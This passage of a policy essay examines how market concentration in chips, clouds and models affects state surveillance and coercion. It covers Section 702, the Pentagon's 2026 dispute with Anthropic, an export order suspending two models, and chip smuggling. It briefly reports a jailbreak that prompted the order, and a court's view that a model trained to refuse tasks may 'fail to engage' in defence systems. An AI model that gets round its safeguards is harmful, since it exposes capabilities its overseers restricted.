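Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

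Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. According to the summary, the law firm Covington & Burling had by then completed its work without changing its factual findings. The lawyers and Microsoft relied on the company's own business data, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not look at anything the ministry had stored. Such records can show how much storage a customer used, but not whose calls it stored or what officers did with them. The public account also does not specify which parts of the *Guardian*'s reporting the evidence supported.

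Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its commitments to customer privacy. An identity check would have made no difference, since Microsoft knew who its customer was. Any plan that relies on cloud companies to detect abuse by governments has a serious weakness, because the privacy rules that stop a provider from looking at its customers' data also stop it from seeing that a customer is spying on millions of people.

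Microsoft's withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance either. The company's summary mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, but doesn't confirm that it did. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, and Azure cloud and AI services, including translation. If the ministry did move the data, the withdrawal caused it some inconvenience and the expense of moving. A refusal by every large provider would have cost more, but the ministry could still have bought its own hardware. A company that refuses a government also risks retaliation, which became an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

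### American powers to compel providers

In the Israeli case, the state uploaded its own recordings to the cloud. The United States can also require companies to hand over data they hold. The most far-reaching power has been Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the country through American providers.

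Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act saves work mainly by having a court approve a programme instead of each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and handling the data, and a special court can approve them for up to a year. Intelligence agencies can then direct communications providers to help. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies may not target Americans, but they do collect Americans' messages to and from targets.

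Cost was one of the reasons for Section 702, whose origins the Congressional Research Service describes in *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In May 2007 the FISA court began to require its own approval for every target. The Bush administration complained that individual orders took considerable resources and left a gap in intelligence. Congress passed a temporary law that August and Section 702 the following year.

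Until April 2024, the law covered telecoms carriers, email and remote computing services, and other communication providers with access to people's messages. Congress then added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It exempted homes, restaurants, community facilities, and hotels and other public accommodation.

In the Congressional Record (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee described this as a technical change to close an intelligence gap that had emerged from litigation. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, cites a *New York Times* report that the court had found cloud data centres fell outside the old definition. It objects that the government could simply have added data centres, but chose much broader language to conceal which kind of provider it meant. Goitein (2026) told Congress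 that the range of organisations now within reach was dizzying.

The amendment treats owners of computing equipment more like holders of data. A company that runs a data centre for other firms may now have to help the government, even if it has no direct relationship with the people whose messages pass through. The government could approach one data centre instead of the many small services inside it, though this helps less if those services encrypt their data and keep the keys.

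Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire, and the court can still hold a provider in contempt for disobeying. The current authorisation dates from March 2026, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection under it. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case internet companies began to refuse. Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not decided as of 18 November.

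Without a renewal, officials will generally have to persuade the court, one person at a time, that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. If each application took ten hours, a figure assumed only for illustration, covering the 2025 targets would take 3.5 million hours, or a full year's work for about 1,350 agents at Bankston and Soltani's 2,600 hours each. The agencies would probably abandon most of the targets instead, and many applications would fail the legal test however long officials spent on them. This legal requirement adds to the cost of watching each person, and neither better chips nor fewer suppliers would remove that added cost.

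Smaller procedural requirements may also reduce surveillance. The FBI must usually get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching Section 702 data for information about an American, a rule that Congress wrote into law in 2024. The bureau reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Goitein warns that the true number may be much higher, because the FBI has failed to track all its searches, but PCLOB, the US government's privacy oversight board, considers the programme's protections robust. The cost of computing played no part in the fall, though the figures do not prove that the approval rule caused it.

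The CLOUD Act of 2018 establishes that law enforcement can compel a provider within US jurisdiction to disclose data, even if the provider stores it abroad. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) describes this as a fundamental expansion of American power. Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, considers that reading mistaken because the act changed neither the legal standard nor the procedure for getting an order.

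The CLOUD Act spares investigators from going through a foreign government, but they must still meet the usual legal standard for the data they want, so it is a poor tool for watching a whole population. The act also lets foreign governments request data directly from American providers if they have an agreement with the United States, but only Britain and Australia do. Britain used its agreement to support a demand that Apple decrypt data, although the act says these agreements cannot create new duties to decrypt.

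### Facial recognition and unrest in China

A state may not buy surveillance even when the price is low, and the surveillance may not work. Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied both issues in China in *AI-tocracy*. They combined records of almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database of events in news reports. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology and more cameras to go with it in the quarter after unrest in their area.

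The effect of these purchases is harder to measure, because police are likely to buy more where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects the likelihood of protest but does not depend on police purchases. They found that weather favourable to protest led to less unrest in places where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition technology than in places where they had not. They concluded that the technology helps suppress unrest, although they could not estimate its effect directly. Places with more of it may also have had more police or stricter officials, and news reports miss some protests, especially under censorship.

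The study provides evidence that a state will pay for automated analysis and gain politically from it, but it cannot show whether concentrated ownership of compute makes this easier. Beraja and colleagues compared places by how much facial recognition they had bought, not by how many suppliers served them. Local authorities were also buying tools to analyse footage from public security cameras, so they did not need to get data from hundreds of companies. A study of concentration would have to keep the technology constant and vary the number of firms that hold the data or the chips.

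### Monitoring under the licensing example

The licensing example is mainly a form of user monitoring, where the number of firms has a much larger effect on the cost per person watched. Suppose that 10,000 customers rent clusters above the threshold and that F is again $1 million. Dealing with seven providers would cost $700 per customer, while dealing with 500 would cost $50,000. The government would also learn from the register which companies run large AI services, and the staff and legal channels set up to handle it would make later demands for data cheaper. The proposal does not forbid using them for that purpose. The 300-chip cluster that could read 10 million people's text would not need a licence, because the threshold is 1,000 chips.

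## What coercion costs a state

A government can learn what people are doing with AI by monitoring them, but to stop them or to get an AI service for itself, it needs cooperation from the companies that supply chips and models. It can order or threaten these companies, but officials then have to find legal authority, defend it in court and look for another supplier if the first still refuses. Whether a concentrated market makes coercion easier depends on what the government wants.

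### Blocking a use and obtaining a service

To block a use, a state must bind every supplier, because a customer whom one company turns away can go to another. To obtain a service, it needs only one willing supplier. Suppose that suppliers decide independently, that each obeys a ban with probability 0.9, and that each agrees to help with a contentious government project with probability 0.2. These values are illustrative. With n suppliers:

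chance that every supplier obeys the ban = 0.9^n

chance that at least one supplier agrees to help = 1 − 0.8^n

The ban holds with probability 0.59 if there are five suppliers, but only 0.005 if there are 50, since on average five of the 50 will ignore it. With 50 suppliers, each would have to obey with probability 0.99 for the ban to hold with probability 0.59 again. The chance of finding help rises from 0.67 with five suppliers to almost 1 with 50. Concentration therefore makes the ban easier to enforce, but can make help harder to find.

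The formulas do not account for capacity. A supplier that defies a ban can supply the customer only if it has spare chips, and a state that needs a very large cluster may have to persuade several owners.

### When one government presses every firm

Suppliers rarely decide independently, because they read the same court rulings and one government can threaten them all in the same week. In the table, each firm's probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.2, and only the correlation between the firms' decisions changes. In the middle rows, all the firms make the same choice half the time and decide independently the rest of the time.

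| Aim and behaviour | 5 suppliers | 50 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Block: firms decide independently | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| Block: firms move together half the time | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Block: firms always move together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Obtain: firms decide independently | 0.67 | almost 1 |
| Obtain: firms move together half the time | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Obtain: firms always move together | 0.20 | 0.20 |

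If the firms always move together, their number makes no difference, because the state is in effect dealing with one firm. This helps a state that wants to block and hurts one that wants to obtain, but only while each firm's willingness stays the same, and threats are meant to change that willingness. If threats raise the chance that a firm helps from 0.2 to 0.6, a state facing five independent firms has a 0.99 probability of getting help from at least one. Concentration then offers almost no protection, and threatening five firms takes less work than threatening 50.

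In 2026 the US government tried both kinds of coercion on Anthropic. During the winter it tried to obtain a service that Anthropic had refused to provide, and in June it blocked the use of two models.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive about two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

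CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to reports cited in a press release, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A payment card or an internet address may suggest which country a customer is in, but neither proves citizenship, and the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. To block only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to check the identity documents of what it said were hundreds of millions of users.

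In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. These controls would have spared American users the suspension in June. They would also let a later order single out people by nationality with little effect on anyone else, which removes one practical reason for a government to hesitate.

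According to the press release, the Commerce Department issued the directive because of concerns about the models' security capabilities. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details, but it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had received verbal evidence of the technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

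This account comes from a company that had just lost two products and had a strong reason to play down the flaw. The company also conceded that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, which would give access to a wide range of dangerous capabilities at once. The government had a plausible reason to worry about these models in particular. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in May a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, described an earlier Mythos model as a national security matter in its own right because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities.

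Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It argued that applying the June standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all releases of new frontier models. It still complied with the order, which it called a misunderstanding, and said it was working to restore access.

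The order itself required little more of the government than writing a letter. Only one company had to obey, since Anthropic controls access to its own models, and its customers bore most of the damage. But if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order blocked two products and left the capability on the market. To block the capability, the government would have had to restrict OpenAI and every other developer of a comparable model, and no developer can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

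### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to keep using Claude, but on different terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses".

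Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The argument about surveillance is consistent with the falling cost of reading people's messages.

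On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of other business. The Biden administration also relied on it to require reports on large AI models and clusters. Of the powers in this dispute, it comes closest to letting the state obtain a service directly, because the state does not need a willing supplier. Hegseth chose exclusion instead, so neither court had to decide whether the act can make a company supply an AI model on terms it rejects.

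His two threats rest on opposite claims, that Anthropic is essential to national security and that it is a danger to it. They made more sense as bargaining, because each gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. The formal designation followed on 3 March, but the next morning Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote that the two sides were very close.

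A state can punish a supplier quickly but may go on depending on it for months, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic while it replaced Claude. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen on 1 September. The fast-tracked migration was still under way on 11 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In the meantime, the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

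Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. One of them, OpenAI, announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Yet OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Who is right depends on how the contracts define these uses and on who can check compliance. The Pentagon found another supplier of AI models, but it may not have found one willing to do what Anthropic had refused.

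### Two rulings on two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may do such things "or otherwise manipulate" a product.

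Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled on the first law on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the company did not meet the statutory definition, that the designation was arbitrary, and that Hegseth had skipped required procedures. The law allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the government's record did not show which ones it had considered. She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by denying Anthropic a hearing before acting, and the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism.

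Lin's ruling relied heavily on the fact that Anthropic cannot alter Claude, shut it down or see what the military asks it after delivering the model. The government had first warned of hidden access but then abandoned that argument, leaving only its claim that it could not trust a company so critical of it. Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since officials had threatened to declare Anthropic essential, kept negotiating after the designation and later discussed collaborating on Mythos. She left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which she called a secondary boycott, went beyond what the statute allowed.

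The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company manipulates a product when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he thought the statute concerned a supplier's actions, not its motives.

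The majority saw a real danger that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery does not fully answer this concern, because the company can build in a refusal beforehand. However, the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Lin noted in her order that the government had not explained in the record why such tests would miss the problem.

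The judges also read the government's motives differently. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, since it had dealt with the company for years despite the company's public advocacy on AI safety. The four-page memo behind the designation contains support for both courts' readings. In it, Michael wrote that the risk had risen when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it became hostile in the press.

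Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and therefore covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor who openly enforces lawful restrictions must give way to the secretary or risk being officially labeled a national security threat. National Law Review adds that the same reading could cover an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

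The government's case is strongest on wartime control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty justifies choosing another supplier, which neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed, but it is a weaker reason to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

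On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

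In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the September ruling stands. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, and complained that its terms barred weapons development. RedState, which is friendly to the administration, reports that Anthropic had permitted that use.

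### Whether large firms resist better

Anthropic was well placed to refuse. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. It could pay for two lawsuits at once and attract attention. Trade associations, former judges, former service secretaries, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed supporting briefs, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The military also had trouble doing without Claude, but it would have no such trouble with an ordinary product from a small company.

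A government also has more to threaten when a company is large. Anthropic told the court that the designation put contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars at risk, far more than the Pentagon was paying. A cloud company may have government contracts, security clearances, export licences and planning applications at stake. A small firm with no government business has less to lose in this way, and officials may not bother to press it.

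Anthropic's wealth may have counted against it in court. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances. In September the majority observed that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A smaller firm could more easily show that it faced ruin, but might go bankrupt before the court ruled. Anthropic waited more than five months for its first final ruling, although a preliminary injunction in March had blocked part of the ban.

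Neither case supports a general rule that large firms resist better. If Hegseth was right about the other vendors, several large companies faced a similar demand and only Anthropic refused openly, so resources alone don't explain the refusal. Anthropic said that dropping its restrictions would erode the purpose for which it was founded. It refused to provide a service in February and fought in court for months, but when it faced a ban in June, it switched off two models within hours. This fits the assumption that firms obey bans more readily than demands for help, though one company's behaviour isn't enough to estimate the probabilities.

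### From model developers to owners of compute

Both cases involve a model developer rather than an owner of compute. Claude is a distinctive product that only Anthropic makes, while an H100 does the same work whoever owns it. A government that wants chips for a contentious project can buy or rent them from any willing supplier, so an owner who refuses has less power to stop the project than the developer of an unusually capable model. Microsoft could deny Unit 8200 its services but could not stop it from looking for another cloud. The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to replace a cloud provider, except for a customer that needs a very large cluster at short notice.

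One letter was enough to block Fable 5 because one company controlled access to it. To deny a customer all large-scale compute, the government would have to order every provider with spare chips to refuse service, which is easier when there are only a few large owners. Each provider could then close the customer's account and stop everything the customer runs on its chips. Anthropic, by contrast, cannot stop a model it has already delivered to the Pentagon's systems.

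That ability also puts the provider at risk. The fear that a provider might disable a system during a military operation turned out to have little basis in Anthropic's case, but would be reasonable if the system ran in a commercial data centre. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act, the government might not need evidence that the provider intended to disable the system.

Hegseth's February announcement came closest to coercion through compute. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main suppliers of compute, both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, its ban on all business with Anthropic would have forced them to choose between their military contracts and one of their largest customers. If both had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost much of the hardware on which it trains and runs Claude, without the government needing any law about compute. The formal designation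 was narrower, leaving contractors free to use Claude outside their Pentagon work. Lin's ruling against the wider ban now stands, but such a threat can do damage before a court blocks it.

### Cut-off orders under the licensing example

The licensing example gives the government power to block service but no express power to obtain it. If the seven largest owners each obeyed a cut-off order independently with probability 0.9, the probability that all seven would obey is 0.48. The threat of losing a licence might raise each owner's probability to 0.99 and the joint probability to 0.93. With 50 licensed providers, the joint probability would be only 0.61 even if each obeyed with probability 0.99. An order could also affect far more people than intended, as in June. The provider must identify its own customer, such as Anthropic, but not the people who use Claude, so a cut-off aimed at some of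 those users could stop the service for all of them. The proposal also doesn't forbid officials from using the licence as leverage for other demands. A provider that expects trouble over its renewal may agree to help the state without ever receiving an order it could challenge in court.

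## Controlling chips through exports and location checks

A cut-off order works only if the government knows who operates the chips. Export controls apply earlier, by restricting who may buy them. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC fabricates most of them, which should make the controls cheap to enforce. But neither company can easily track a chip after the sale, when it may pass through several traders before anyone switches it on.

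### How an export control works

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain countries or customers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences and defines the controlled chips mainly by their technical performance. Many of Nvidia's chips go from Taiwan to customers elsewhere without entering the United States, so the rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

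A country that can't buy chips may try to make them, so governments also control chip-making equipment. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence. The company still sells older types there and expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Machines already in Chinese factories keep working under a sales ban, but they need parts and maintenance, so a government can still exert some control over them by restricting servicing.

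### American policy since October 2022

When export rules set a published threshold, chipmakers have an incentive to design products that fall just below it. The first rules, in October 2022, limited a chip's arithmetic speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that kept the arithmetic speed but had slower links. When officials restricted those versions a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has plenty of memory.

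In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement worldwide. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally rescinded it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Rescinding it also ended a control on exporting the parameters of the most advanced models.

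US policy towards China itself loosened in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). In January 2026 BIS began to consider such sales case by case. The H200 matches the H100 in computing speed and has more memory, but it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain barred from sale to China.

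The November rule tightened controls on other countries by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. It also requires a licence to supply these chips to data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Chip factories need a licence to hand over advanced chips unless the US government has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. This adds a check at TSMC, where a Chinese company might otherwise order chips through a front company. The requirement also harms bystanders such as Israeli designers, who can't qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

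### How many chips get through

Chip designers often do not sell directly to the company that will use the chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who explains that a chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. The chip trade is much less concentrated at the points where smugglers get hold of chips than it is in design and manufacturing.

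Indictments and news reports have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total number of chips smuggled. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI built statistical models on this evidence. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggled chips that nobody has detected. The total is twice the known amount if that share is half, and ten times if it is 90 per cent.

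Estimates of AI chip smuggling span wide ranges. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for tougher controls, values 140,000 chips at $5 billion to $7 billion, or $36,000 to $50,000 each. *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) reports that Epoch AI puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

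Nvidia has called chip smuggling a drop in the bucket. It puts the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of 1 per cent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). That figure excludes smuggling that hasn't reached the courts. Epoch estimates that between 1.5 and 8 per cent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was smuggled to China. Chinese companies legally owned only about 1 million H100-equivalents, so on that estimate smuggling supplied between 22 and 62 per cent of the country's total.

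On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### The criminal cases of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable. A broker has since pleaded guilty in New York over the diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, which may be the same scheme. At the Center for AI Safety's implied price per chip, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 to 70,000 chips.

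Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August over illegal exports of the B300, a Blackwell chip. On 1 October American authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with paperwork that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and a large Nvidia customer, is also under criminal investigation in the United States and says it follows export laws.

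Trade records reveal much smaller amounts. For *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), the research group C4ADS searched Chinese government records, customs data and company registers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the group found that Chinese research institutions had recently bought 56 chips worth $1.7 million, and that $13.4 million of restricted chips were routed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named, so both sums are minimums. Its largest finding, about who owned a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips, came from studying shell companies. An analyst with public documents can find small sales quite cheaply, but finding the big schemes seems to require investigators who can trace company ownership or get a participant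 to talk.

Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as breaking up large smuggling rings to reduce later diversion, and he thinks nobody should expect it to stop all smuggling. By that standard the prosecutions are a partial success, but estimates of total smuggling are too uncertain to show whether it has fallen.

### Slowing a rival and stopping one

A control that leaks may still delay a rival. Suppose that the rival's compute would grow by a factor of g each year, and that the control leaves it with a fraction f of what it would otherwise have. It then reaches any given amount of compute late by

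delay in years = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

If compute triples each year, as the world's stock did in 2025, halving the rival's supply delays it by about eight months, and cutting the supply by 90 per cent delays it by about two years. If compute only doubles each year, the delays rise to one year and a little over three years. Stopping the rival altogether would require cutting its supply almost to zero and keeping it there.

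The same formula gives a rough estimate of the value of enforcement. If smuggled chips raised China's compute from 1 million H100-equivalents to between 1.29 and 2.6 million, and China's supply also triples each year, smuggling saved Chinese developers between three and ten months. These numbers describe total compute, which isn't the same as progress in AI, because a government can give one favoured developer a large share of a small national stock of chips, and a developer with better algorithms needs fewer chips.

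The value of a delay depends on its purpose. A few months could help a government fix a security flaw before a rival can exploit it, but they do little for a policy meant to keep a rival from ever having advanced AI.

### Huawei and the case that controls speed up substitutes

The formula treats f as fixed, but Chinese manufacturers can raise it, and critics of export controls argue that the controls encourage them to. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, cites satellites as a precedent. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. The former congressman, who voted for the law, thinks it damaged the industry it was meant to protect. Nvidia's Huang similarly argues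 that curbs give the Chinese market to Huawei.

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall. If Townhall's numbers are right, the Center for AI Safety's claim that Huawei can make only 200,000 a year is out of date. Counting chips overstates Huawei's position, because most of its chips are slower than Nvidia's. If each is half as fast as an H100, the shipments equal 286,000 H100s, which is close to the low estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

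Huawei's growth fits the critics' argument but doesn't prove it, since China was subsidising its own chip industry well before 2022. Beijing itself also restricts purchases of American chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The stockpile would add 60 per cent to the compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. American rules are no longer the main obstacle for these chips. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

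The critics could reply that Beijing restricts imports because it learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers. That is plausible. If it is true, lifting the controls now would not win the market back, which weakens the commercial case for selling more.

The satellite comparison doesn't hold for chipmaking equipment, because foreign satellite makers could replace American parts with parts from elsewhere, while a Chinese chip factory has no other source of extreme ultraviolet machines. Controls on finished chips give Chinese manufacturers more customers, but controls on equipment limit how many good chips they can make for those customers. A government that restricts chips but allows equipment to be sold freely would help Chinese manufacturers both gain customers and supply them.

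### Locating a chip by signal delay

A licence states where a chip should go, but BIS has few ways to check whether it stays there. It relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to customers abroad. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices are of little use after someone unpacks the servers.

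Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in the country where it is allowed to be. The most studied version times how long the chip takes to answer a server at a known place, called a landmark. The server sends the chip a random number over the network, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that companies already use such signatures commercially and that researchers have demonstrated the check on H100s.

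Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the greatest possible distance is

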